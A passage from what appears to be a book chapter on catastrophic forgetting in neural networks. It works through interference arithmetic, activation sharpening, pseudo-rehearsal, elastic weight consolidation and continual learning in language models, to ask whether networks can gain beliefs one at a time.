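McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network had 2,600 weights, far too many to follow by hand, but three are enough to show how a new item can damage an old one. Take a memory with three input units and one output unit, and no hidden units, bias or S-shaped curve. Each input k is a list of three numbers, and the output is their weighted sum:

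output = w·k = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃k₃

Mathematicians call this sum the inner product of w and k. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every input has length 1, meaning the squares of its three numbers add up to 1.

Suppose the output for a new input k is wrong by e (the desired output minus the actual one). With a learning rate of 1, the delta rule adds e times k to the weights. The output for k then rises by e(k·k), which is just e because k·k = 1, so a single step removes the whole error. But the same step also affects an old input k′:

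new output for k′ = (w + ek)·k′ = w·k′ + e(k·k′)

The old answer changes by e(k·k′), the size of the correction times the overlap between the two inputs. If the overlap is zero, the old answer does not change.

For example, let the weights be (1, 0, 0). The old input (1, 0, 0) gives 1, which is correct. A new input (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 0.6 but should give 0, so the error e is −0.6. The delta rule adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the weights become (0.64, −0.48, 0). The new input now gives 0, but the old one gives 0.64. The old output has fallen by 0.36, which is the correction of 0.6 times the overlap of 0.6 between the two inputs.

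McCloskey and Cohen's inputs overlapped far more than this. The codes for 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 shared six of their seven active units, an overlap of about 0.86 when the inputs are scaled to length 1. In a memory without hidden units, correcting the output for one of these sums would change the output for the other by about 86% as much.

### An update that spares the old item

The damage in the example was avoidable. With weights of (1, −0.75, 0), the new input gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and the old input still gives 1. We can find these weights by removing the part of the new input that it shares with the old one, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0). This vector is at right angles to the old input, so adding any multiple of it to the weights doesn't change the old answer, and we can choose the multiple that makes the new answer 0.

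Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, give the general formula. If r is the part of the new input at right angles to all the old inputs, then

change in weights = (e / r·r) × r

They trace the ordinary correction back to a one-layer network that Widrow and Hoff built in 1960. It followed a principle of minimal disturbance, fixing the current error while disturbing stored responses as little as possible. The ordinary correction makes the smallest change to the weights that will fix the new item. In the example, it moves them a distance of 0.6, while the update that spares the old item moves them 0.75. The smaller change therefore does more harm to the old answer, which is another reason not to read much into how widely the weights of Network A and Network B differed.

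Ordinary corrections can reach the same weights if training keeps returning to the old item. Correcting the old answer from 0.64 back to 1 gives weights of (1, −0.48, 0) and leaves an error of 0.216 on the new item, down from 0.6 at the start. Each further round cuts that error to 36% of its previous value, and the weights approach (1, −0.75, 0). The same thing happened on a larger scale when McCloskey and Cohen's network trained on old and new sums together and learned both. If training doesn't return to the old items, the learning rule needs some record of the old inputs, because the current weights alone don't determine which changes would preserve the old answers.

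### When a separate change is possible

Such an update exists whenever the new input is not a linear combination of the stored ones, meaning a sum of multiples of them. Removing everything the new input shares with the stored inputs then leaves a remainder r, and the formula works. If the new input is a linear combination of the stored ones, r is zero. Any change to the weights that keeps all the old answers the same then keeps the new answer the same too, so the memory cannot correct an error on the new input without changing an old answer.

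After learning its two items, the three-weight memory still has room for (0, 0, 1), which doesn't overlap with either input. But (0, 1, 0) equals 1.25 times the second input minus 0.75 times the first, so its output has to be 1.25 × 0 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.75. The memory can't change that output without changing at least one of the two it learned. Three weights can hold at most three independent items. Once they hold three, every other input is a combination of the stored ones, and changing its output changes at least one stored answer.

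The codes in Network A illustrate what this could mean for beliefs. Each input is a code for an animal followed by a code for a feature, so the input for "Cats have fur" equals the input for "Cats have paws" plus that for "Dogs have fur" minus that for "Dogs have paws". Suppose a memory without hidden units outputs exactly 1 for each of those last three propositions. It must then output 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for "Cats have fur", even if it was never taught that. A person could believe the first three and deny the fourth, perhaps after meeting only hairless cats, but this memory cannot store that combination. The restriction looks a little like logical closure, but it comes from how the propositions are coded, not from any logical relation between them.

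A memory can avoid interference without giving each item its own weights. Consider a memory with four weights and the inputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Correcting the answer to either input changes all four weights, but the overlap between the inputs is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the other answer stays the same. The memory can therefore gain or lose either item alone, even though both are stored across the same weights.

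Whether Ramsey, Stich and Garon's networks can change one belief at a time depends on how much the items overlap, whether there is spare capacity, and whether the learning rule uses it. Storing everything in one set of weights does not by itself settle the question.

The negative numbers matter in the four-weight example. If activations can only be zero or positive, two inputs have zero overlap only when they share no active units. At the 1993 workshop that French reported on, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky described recoding inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, which substantially reduced interference.

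### Networks with hidden units

Hidden units recode the inputs, so a network that has them can escape the restriction on "Cats have fur". The arithmetic of interference carries over approximately. The gradient of an output is a list with one number per weight, giving the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation on a new item moves the weights along the gradient of its output, so for a small step

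change in old output ≈ learning rate × e × (gradient for new item · gradient for old item)

In the three-weight memory, the gradient of the output is simply the input, which gives the earlier formula again. With one layer of hidden units and a plain sum at the output, the inner product of the gradients has two parts:

Σ hⱼh′ⱼ + (k·k′) Σ vⱼ²sⱼs′ⱼ

Here hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the activations of hidden unit j for the two items, vⱼ is its weight to the output, and sⱼ and s′ⱼ are the slopes of its S-shaped curve at those activations. The first part is the overlap between the two patterns of hidden activation. The second part depends on the overlap between the inputs, but a hidden unit contributes little to it if its activation for either item is near 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. Two similar inputs can therefore interfere very little if their hidden patterns differ enough.

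The update that spares old items also reduces forgetting in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) stored gradients for a sample of old items and removed from each new step the part that lay along those gradients. They trained the network on five versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. After all five, the network classified 60.6% of digits in the first version correctly with ordinary training and 79.5% with their method. A network that also kept training on the old data reached 93.2%.

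The method helped a good deal, but the network still lost some of its old knowledge. One likely reason is that gradients change as the weights change, so a stored gradient is accurate only near the weights at which it was calculated. Consistent with this, Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made the results worse. Storage is another difficulty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that each stored gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights. A thousand gradients for a network with a billion weights would take up a trillion numbers.

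Peng and Vidal describe a version that works layer by layer and keeps every old output exactly the same, however large the steps. It changes each layer only in directions at right angles to the activation patterns that old items produce there. But as the number of items grows, those patterns often come to fill all the available directions, and then no weights can change at all. Engineers usually get round this by protecting only the most important directions, which gives up the guarantee. A deep network can therefore run out of room for separate changes much as the three-weight memory does. (Some methods for editing single facts in language models rely on the same algebra.)

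Lack of room doesn't explain McCloskey and Cohen's result, though, since their network could learn all the sums together.

### How similar do two items have to be?

One might expect interference to increase steadily with similarity. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, showed that this is wrong for some pairs of tasks. They studied memories without hidden units that learn one task perfectly and then another, where a task may be a single item or many. If each task is a single item and θ is the angle between the two inputs, then after one pass through both the forgetting is at most

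½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ)

where forgetting means the average squared error on the tasks seen so far. This is zero at 0° and 90°, and largest at 45°. At 90° there is no overlap to carry the correction across. Near 0° there is plenty of overlap, but learning the first item has already taught the memory most of the second, so there is little left to correct. In between, both the correction and the overlap are substantial.

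That explanation depends on Evron and colleagues' assumption that some set of weights of limited size fits both tasks, which implies that very similar inputs have similar correct answers. Many facts don't fit this pattern, as when two people with nearly the same name have quite different phone numbers. If the old answer is 1 and the new one has to be 0, as in the three-weight example, learning the new one lowers the old answer by the square of the overlap, which is 0.36 at an overlap of 0.6 and 0.98 at 0.99. This agrees with what French told the 1993 workshop, that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer coincides with a large error at the output. McCloskey and Cohen's word lists produced both high overlap and large error, because they paired the same syllables with new adjectives.

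Even under the favourable assumption, a long enough sequence of tasks can make a network forget almost everything it learned earlier. Evron and colleagues constructed such a sequence, in which each task is very similar to the one before but the last is nearly at right angles to most of the others. If the tasks instead recur in a cycle or in random order, the forgetting eventually shrinks towards zero. Repetition also changes which pairs of tasks interfere most, and after many rounds nearly identical tasks cause the most forgetting, because each round corrects so little of the remaining error.

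Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a similar peak in networks with hidden units. They trained a "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, and varied how similar the teachers' input weights were. The student had separate output weights for each teacher and enough hidden units to imitate both. It forgot the most about the first teacher when the two teachers were moderately similar, and relatively little when they were unrelated or identical. The researchers suggested that the student can more easily use separate hidden units for unrelated teachers. *Maslow's Hammer in Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) develops this idea and attributes the peak to a trade-off between reusing hidden units and activating others.

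Teachers can also be similar in how they use their hidden units to produce an answer. For example, a network could use the same features of a handwritten digit to decide whether it is odd or whether it is greater than 4, but would have to combine them differently. When Lee and colleagues varied both kinds of similarity, the amount of forgetting also depended on when they measured it. Learning a very similar second task could cause a lot of forgetting of the first, which further training on the second task partly reversed. A test straight after the new learning may therefore give a different result from a later one.

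### French's overlap hypothesis

Robert French argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1991) that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between distributed representations. He measured the overlap between two representations by taking the smaller of their activations at each hidden unit and averaging the results. For example, the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

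To reduce the overlap, he added a procedure called activation sharpening to ordinary training. It concentrates each pattern on a few hidden units:

1. Feed an item forward and record the activations of the hidden units.
2. Raise the activation A of the most active unit, or the few most active, to A + α(1 − A), and lower each of the others to A − αA. French set α to 0.2, so one-unit sharpening turns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) into (0.16, 0.08, 0.92, 0.08).
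3. Treat the difference between the original and sharpened activations as an error, and use backpropagation to adjust the weights from the input layer to the hidden layer.
4. Feed the item through the whole network again and train it in the usual way.

Training hardly changes the weights leading out of a nearly inactive unit, so a new item with a sharpened pattern, in which only a few units are strongly active, mainly disturbs old items that rely on those same units.

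French's test came closer to adding a single belief than McCloskey and Cohen's. He trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations, taught it one more, and then tested one of the original eleven. The network did very badly on it. The error on the worst output unit was almost always above 0.95, when the largest possible error was about 1. So one new item could be enough to ruin an old answer, at least in a very small network. French then counted the training cycles the network needed to relearn the old association, averaged over twenty runs:

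| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn the old item |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

Sharpening one or two units greatly reduced the relearning time, and the overlap between patterns followed roughly the same curve. Relearning time measures savings, so the experiment shows that sharpening preserved more of the original learning. It doesn't show that the sharpened networks still gave the old answer, because French did not exempt them from his remark about doing badly on the first test.

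The hypothesis also needed revising. In French's *Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (1994), a network with ten hidden units learned to identify the parties of fifty members of the US Congress from their votes. It then learned ten invented mavericks, who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other, and completely forgot the original fifty. The mavericks might justify being less sure about an unfamiliar politician's party, but not forgetting the parties of the original fifty.

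Here, relearning took longer after sharpening one or two units than after ordinary training. The average overlap was low only because most hidden units were inactive for both parties. The few active units were largely the same for both, and when their weights changed, few other active units could compensate. French concluded that patterns need to be well separated and also spread over many units. A new procedure pushed each pattern away from the previous one, and pushed it further when the correct answers differed more. This cut relearning time by more than half compared with ordinary training.

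### The cost of less overlap

French expected from the start that reducing overlap would also reduce a network's ability to answer new questions. A look-up table has no overlap, so new entries never damage old ones, but it has no answers to questions that aren't already in it. Network A correctly classified "Cats have legs" without having trained on it.

In the three-weight memory, learning about k changes the answer for k′ by exactly e(k·k′), even if the memory was never trained on k′. We call this change generalisation when the new information supports it, and interference when it spoils a correct answer. If no two inputs overlapped, the memory would have no interference, but it also couldn't generalise.

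Researchers disagreed about whether sharpening harms generalisation in practice. Lewandowsky told the 1993 workshop that, in his simulations, sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation. Generalisation did suffer when he reduced overlap by making each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs. French replied that Lewandowsky's evidence concerned the overall level of output activation, which can stay the same while the pattern changes. In French's example, a network with three hidden units and five output units learns three items, each of which activates a single hidden unit. Two of the output units are off for all three items and then stay off for any new input, so the network loses distinctions that an ordinary one could make. He also pointed out that ten hidden units allow only ten patterns if just one unit can be active at a time. The three-item example shows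 how sharpening can do harm, but it doesn't establish how much harm sharpening usually does.

For a network to gain beliefs one at a time, items should ideally overlap only where one is evidence about the other. No fixed code for animals can achieve this in a memory without hidden units. Learning that robins lay eggs should affect the memory's answer about whether sparrows lay eggs, but learning that robins have red breasts should not affect its answer about whether sparrows have them. If the codes for "lay eggs" and "have red breasts" have the same length, the robin and sparrow inputs overlap equally in both cases, so a correction of a given size to the robin answer changes the sparrow answer by the same amount.

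A hidden layer can learn to treat the two cases differently if its earlier training allows it. This may partly explain why Hetherington's pretrained networks showed almost no interference. According to French, Hetherington's explanation was that relevant prior knowledge led the networks to encode new items with less overlap than an untrained network would, even though nobody had specified which items to keep apart.

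## Can a network learn new things and keep the old?

A person can learn where their keys are without going back over everything else they know. Some philosophers call this atomistic learning, because it requires training only on the new item. People and most other animals do it all the time. In a grant abstract archived on Grantome, the applicants noted that accounts of learning usually assume people can acquire beliefs one at a time. They added that if people do learn this way, it threatens models of learning that use fully distributed networks.

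The argument for that conclusion starts from the fact that, in a network with a fixed architecture, the input and the weights determine the output. If every weight can change whenever the network learns something, learning a new item can change any old answer, and training on the new item alone does nothing to correct the old answers that change. Giving each item its own input unit would not help if the items still shared later weights. The argument makes exceptions for a full memory, which has to lose something to gain something, and for further beliefs that a person infers from the new one. The three-weight memory did learn a new item without disturbing an old one, but only because the calculation used the old input, which an atomistic learner has to do without.

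Learning slowly is not enough to keep a network from forgetting. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, trained a small network to reproduce twelve patterns, then taught it two new associations designed to disrupt them. He tried learning rates as low as 0.0001. In fifty runs, the network never got more than one of the twelve old patterns right afterwards, and relearning them took as long as learning them the first time.

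Another idea is to prevent what is learned about one item from affecting others, but that would also stop useful generalisation. Blocking this effect only around exceptions, such as the fact that penguins can't fly, would require predicting where exceptions will occur.

### Training on the network's own answers

Rehearsal, which mixes old items into the training on new ones, solves the problem if the old items are available and the network has room for everything. Often the old items are not available. French gave the example of his grandfather's kitchen table, which he still remembered vividly after twenty years, although he had never seen it again and had seen thousands of other tables.

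In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed using stand-ins that the network can produce for itself. His method, pseudo-rehearsal, works like this:

1. Before teaching the new item, feed random inputs into the trained network.
2. Record the network's output for each. An input together with its recorded output is a pseudopattern.
3. Train the network on the new item and the pseudopatterns together. If an old response starts to drift, the error on nearby pseudopatterns pulls it back.
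4. Before the next new item, generate a fresh set of pseudopatterns, which will now also reflect the item just learned.

French built this procedure into a network with two parts. One part stores the old knowledge and supplies pseudopatterns. The other learns the new item along with them, then passes its weights back to the first. He trained the network to identify the parties of twenty members of the US Congress from their voting records, one politician at a time, then tested it on all twenty. An ordinary network got around 40% right. Adding five pseudopatterns to each new item raised the score to 65%, and adding fifty raised it to 85%. Forgetting also became gradual, and the network forgot the earliest politicians most.

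In *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*, Ans and Rousset (2000) got better results by using two complete networks and cleaning up the pseudopatterns. To do the cleaning, they sent each random input around a loop between the hidden and input layers several times, which moves the activity towards patterns the network has learned. The main network learned 916 sums in decimal notation and then 229 in octal, where 7 + 46 = 53 becomes 7 + 56 = 65. An extra pair of input units marked which notation applied. Without pseudopatterns, the network forgot many of the decimal sums. With them, its score on those sums dipped and then returned to 100%. It also recovered fully in a harder condition, where the old task was a quite different operation on the same numbers.

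In another experiment, Ans and Rousset trained a network on twenty arbitrary pairs of patterns, then used it to generate pseudopatterns for training a second, untrained network. They threw away every pseudopattern that was at all close to one of the twenty pairs, which left 12.7% of them. The second network learned from these alone and got all twenty original pairs right. So the first network had passed on its whole pattern of responses, including the twenty pairs, rather than a list of items. A network using pseudo-rehearsal relearns everything each time, so only one answer appears to have changed even though the items are still not separate.

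(It may produce a little separation along the way. French found that the more pseudopatterns he used, the fewer hidden units the network relied on to represent a category, much as with activation sharpening.)

### Is it enough to look atomistic?

A network that trains on fifty pseudopatterns and one new item is not, strictly speaking, learning one item at a time. It only looks that way from outside because the teacher presents one item and the network ends up with one new answer.

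A network seems to count as changing one belief at a time if it looks that way from outside. The story of Henry's nap concerns what he believes before and after it, and common sense implies nothing about what his brain did in between. Whether beliefs are stored separately is a different question, and Ans and Rousset's second network is some evidence that they aren't.

The outside view has to cover the whole period of learning, though, and Ans and Rousset's main network gave wrong answers to old sums for a while before it recovered. A man who forgot his arithmetic for ten minutes whenever he learned where something was would not fit the common-sense picture. The other network in their design still held the old sums while the main one was getting them wrong, so a system that could consult both might not show the lapse in its answers.

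Another objection is that pseudo-rehearsal preserves too much. Most random inputs are meaningless, but the procedure protects the network's responses to them as strongly as its correct answers, because it has no way to separate what the network was taught from what happened to be in the weights. It also protects mistakes, which may spread to similar inputs and produce persistent errors that were not in the training data.

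Part of this is not a fault by the standard used here. Someone who wrongly thinks that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet* should still think so after hearing where the keys are. The bigger problem is that pseudopatterns also resist reasonable changes. Suppose a network gives the answer that sparrows don't lay eggs, and then learns that robins do. Any pseudopatterns near the sparrow item will preserve the old answer. The network still passes the test for side changes, because the test permits reasonable changes without requiring them, but it has gained its new belief partly by not drawing inferences from it.

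### Language models that rehearse

Language models can make far better pseudopatterns than random noise, because they can generate text similar to their training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a small model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed completely. When they froze a copy of the model before each new task and added examples generated by the copy to the training data, the model lost no accuracy on earlier tasks.

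They then trained a version of Llama with about a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To sample its earlier knowledge, they had it generate text from only the marker for the start of a text. Penalising changes in its predictions on those samples almost completely prevented losses on tests of science and general knowledge. Rehearsing in the usual way on text from another model's training data caused more forgetting than no rehearsal. Marek and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar text was itself new material to learn. If so, Robins was right to use the network's own answers for rehearsal, because the aim is to preserve that network's responses.

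A small amount of rehearsal can prevent most of the forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that replays the model's own outputs on earlier tasks. On TRACE, a benchmark of eight tasks learned in sequence, a model with seven billion weights lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks after ordinary training. The drop was 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10% and 2.29 points with a budget of 1%.

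These methods work very well in practice, but like the older ones, they preserve old answers by continuing to train the network on them. Benchmarks also test only a small sample of a model's knowledge. With an average loss of 0.65 points, the model could still have gained many individual facts and lost many others.

### Holding important weights in place

Elastic weight consolidation takes a different approach. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and for several years it was a standard way to reduce forgetting. After the network has learned the old material, the method estimates how important each weight is to it. It then adds a penalty for moving the important ones. *RECALL* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the formula as

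total loss = loss on new material + λ Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²

Here θⱼ is the current value of weight j, θ₀ⱼ is its value before the new training, Fⱼ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. *EWGN* (2025) compares each term to a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

The three-weight memory shows how this can work. Its old input was (1, 0, 0), so the old answer depends only on the first weight. If we measure a weight's importance by the square of the rate at which the old output changes with it, the first weight scores 1 and the others 0. Training on the new input (0.6, 0.8, 0) then leaves the first weight at 1 and moves the second to −0.75. These weights give both answers correctly, and the memory reaches them without further training on the old item.

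Penalizing changes to important weights works less well when items share all their weights. For example, a memory with four weights might store an item with input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and then have to learn one with input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The two inputs have an overlap of 0.5. All four weights are equally important to the old item, so the penalty restrains them equally. The ordinary correction then learns the new item with the smallest penalty, but it changes the old answer by half as much as the new one. A stronger penalty would protect the old answer only by preventing the memory from fully learning the new item. A different update could teach the new item without changing the old answer, but finding it requires knowing which combinations of weights matter, and one importance score per weight doesn't include that information.

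Elastic weight consolidation, unlike rehearsal, is designed to keep items apart in the weights. It succeeds to the extent that the items already depend on different weights, and Ramsey and colleagues said that the items in their networks did not.

The usual way of estimating importance also gives the least protection to the items the network has learned best. Wiest (2026) explains in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* that common versions use the gradient of the error on each old item, which is close to zero when the network has learned the item well. In classification, an item's contribution falls with the square of the gap between the network's confidence and 100%, so an item it gets right with 99% confidence counts for roughly a hundredth as much as one it gets right with 90%. In the three-weight memory, where the old answer was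 exactly right, this version would give no protection.

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), Liu and Chang identified the same weakness in classification. Wiest's more general correction improved accuracy on a set of image-recognition tasks by 2.00 percentage points over the original method, a useful but modest gain.

Researchers now use the method mostly as a baseline. *From Weights to Features* (2026) tested it on a Llama model with eight billion weights. The method scored 0.973 for retention, against 0.92 for unprotected training, but it learned new tasks less well than any other method in the comparison, and its overall score was only 0.008 higher than that of unprotected training. *When to Review* (2026) reports that it also needs much more computing resources than ordinary training when a language model is trained on large amounts of new text.

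A newer method combines ideas from both approaches. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) have a frozen copy of the model generate new inputs from a few retained examples and record its own predictions on them. They use this material only to detect when an update for the new data conflicts with earlier behaviour, and they scale that update down. In experiments with five language models, this preserved more of the earlier behaviour than training on the same material did. The method comes closer than rehearsal to making a separate change, because it adjusts each update to protect old answers instead of repairing them afterwards. But it still has to check updates against those answers, so it isn't atomistic either.

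### What the network already knows

All these methods add something to ordinary training. A network may need less help if it has already learned a lot, as the pretrained networks in McRae and Hetherington's 1993 paper had. French accepted their result but pointed out that it depends on the new items following the same regularities as the earlier ones. Our experience of birds should not help us much with penguins, which lack many of the usual features of birds, or with bats, which have many of them but aren't birds. Yet people learn about both without difficulty. Arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers and where Henry's keys are, may get even less protection from prior knowledge.

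Modern language models have had far more pretraining than McRae and Hetherington's networks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites work by Ramasesh and others as evidence that networks forget less when they are larger and pretrained on more data, but adds that the problem persists.

Marek and colleagues found that size and pretraining can have opposite effects on forgetting. They trained two small models of the same size, one on 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or part of a word) and the other on 17,000. Then they taught both more Spanish while penalising changes to their earlier predictions. The first model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity and could only improve at one language by getting worse at the other. Among models that had reached the same level of performance in pretraining, the larger ones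 forgot less, but rehearsal made more difference than size.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that larger models still need rehearsal. Models with 99 million to 6 billion weights were trained on English, French and German text in turn. Devoting half of the training to rehearsal reduced the average error measure across the three languages from 3.23 to 2.65 in the smallest model and from 1.47 to 0.97 in the largest. The larger models were better overall, so these figures don't measure how much less they forgot.

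A network with spare capacity can learn something new without losing anything old, but spare capacity does not make the network store each item separately. Prior knowledge may help separate them, if Hetherington was right that it reduces overlap.

### Learning from its own attempts

How much a language model forgets also depends on how it learns. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, trying dozens of settings for each method. They then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised training improved the new skill but weakened old ones, while reinforcement learning improved the new skill to a similar level and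 hardly affected the old ones. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can gave similar results.

To find out why, they built a smaller experiment with handwritten digits. The network had to indicate whether a digit was even or odd, and any even label counted as right for an even digit, so there were many equally good ways to do the task. They also tracked how well it remembered an earlier task, recognising pictures of clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the network's output probabilities on the *new* task had moved from their starting values, measured by KL divergence. This accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting here, and 71% in the language models. How much the weights changed did not predict forgetting consistently.

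Reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs less than supervised training does because the model trains on answers it was already fairly likely to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training with the set of correct labels that required the smallest shift in outputs, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

As in the three-weight memory, the smallest change to the weights need not do the least harm. The change in the network's outputs seems to be a better guide to the harm, though other factors may matter too. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports two models that had drifted equally far by a different measure (0.0109 for both), but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

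Reinforcement learning favours solutions that change the model's behaviour less, but it doesn't separate one item from another. It is also poorly suited to teaching a new fact, because it can only reward an answer the model sometimes gives. A model with no information about Henry is very unlikely to produce the correct location of his keys.

A related method avoids this by having a copy of the model, with the fact in its prompt, correct the model's own attempts. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) used this method to teach a model twenty invented facts in sequence. At the end, the model correctly answered 27% to 31% of questions about the first nineteen. It scored 13% when trained on answers the copy had written in advance, so training on its own attempts helped. But ordinary supervised training on varied examples of each fact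 did better than both, at 46%.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Some of what looks like forgetting in language models may not be a loss of knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model on ten examples designed to change its identity, and its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. They found it implausible that ten examples had erased what the model had learned from about 100,000. Palit, Draye and colleagues report in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) that brief training on a few old examples can reverse this kind of forgetting.

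Palit and colleagues found cases where forgetting reversed without the model seeing any old examples again. They first trained a model on biographies of invented people in two groups, A and B. Details such as hometowns and employers came from a different set of possible answers for each group. They then trained the model only on new people whose details came from group B's set. The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

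The collapse follows from the overlap formula for shared weights. Questions of the form "The hometown of so-and-so is" resemble one another regardless of the person, so in the researchers' simplified model any two of them overlap by about the same amount, α. Each correction for a new fact therefore moves the internal representation of every old fact in nearly the same direction, towards the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the network can no longer recover the answers for group A. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the common shift makes them harder to tell apart, and further training partly undoes it. Changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

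The researchers checked this by subtracting the common shift from the model's outputs, which removed the collapse entirely. They also trained OLMo 2, a one-billion-weight language model, on new facts about either invented people or real products. Its recall of previously learned facts fell in both cases but recovered on its own only with the invented people. Removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts in both cases.

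This is stronger evidence than savings that the old facts survived, because nobody retaught them. We say that someone who can't recall a name at the moment still knows it, and we might say the same of the model. But the result is poor evidence that a network can change one belief at a time. Learning about strangers was no reason to stop answering questions about group A, yet the model lost access to all the group A facts together because its representations of them moved together.

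Some forgetting in language models is harder to undo. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that when models trained on new text, much of the forgetting came from changes to the weights used to score output words that were rare in that text. Adjusting the training to protect those weights prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of the eight settings they tried. Correcting the same weights after training recovered less than 5%.

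## Can a language model be taught a single new fact?

The most direct test is to teach a trained network one new fact and then check its other answers, but the early experiments didn't do this. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) came close with language models in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They had 1,320 short texts and normally taught the model only one per experiment, so they could measure each text's effect separately.

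Every text contained one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Some texts were facts about the world, others were fantastical stories, and a few were scrambled words. One text about hurricanes ended with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

The researchers inserted the text into a model's ordinary further training, replacing one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive steps. They then had the model complete other sentences about colours. After training on the hurricane text, the model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion. It also used "vermilion" to describe sand and human skin.

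### How far one text spreads

Sun and colleagues call this effect priming, after the psychologists' term for the way exposure to one thing influences the response to something related. They measured it from the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words:

priming score = average, over the test prompts, of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

A score of 1 means no change. Because the score is a ratio, a high value doesn't prove that any answer changed. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never use the word. So the researchers also had the model generate text, and it produced the keywords more often. Sometimes a keyword replaced an answer the model had been confident about, such as grey for sand.

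The priming was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts were about a different theme, such as countries or jobs after a text about a colour. When the researchers taught the model two texts on different themes at once, each caused as much priming as before.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) taught a model that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago, riding the space toilet that killed the dinosaurs. The number 79 then turned up in the model's answers about how fast mammals run, how far they travelled and how much DNA they have. This effect, called priming, was significantly weaker when the model was taught a sensible text with the same keywords or a scrambled version.

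Anyone who believed the story should also conclude that the dinosaurs died out 79 million years ago, so a change like that would have been reasonable. But the story is no reason to think that mammals run at a speed of 79, just as a link between joy and vermilion is no reason to change a belief about sand. These unsupported changes fail the test for side changes, even though the model had learned only one text.

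It is less clear that the model gained a belief. Some of the texts introduce their claim as one of the nonsensical things in a friend's book, so a reader could trust the text without believing the claim. The researchers measured learning by how strongly the model predicted the keyword in its original context. This shows that the model learned to continue the text, which is weaker evidence of belief than being able to answer related questions.

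### Surprising facts spread more

Sun and colleagues found that the best predictor of how much priming a text would cause was the probability the model gave the text's keyword in its context before training. Texts tended to cause priming when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. This pattern held for three families of language models, PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama, and was already clear after a model had seen a text three times.

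The overlap formula suggests a possible explanation. Larger corrections disturb old answers more, and raising a probability from 0.00001 to nearly 1 takes a larger correction than raising it from 0.1. If this were the full explanation, priming should have increased as the model learned the text better. It did in PaLM-2 but not in Gemma or Llama, and the researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

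Whatever the cause, this makes it harder to change one belief at a time, because much of what is worth telling someone is surprising. For example, if someone's keys are in the refrigerator, a model would probably give "refrigerator" a low probability in a sentence saying so. That makes it the kind of fact that this form of training is most likely to spread to other answers.

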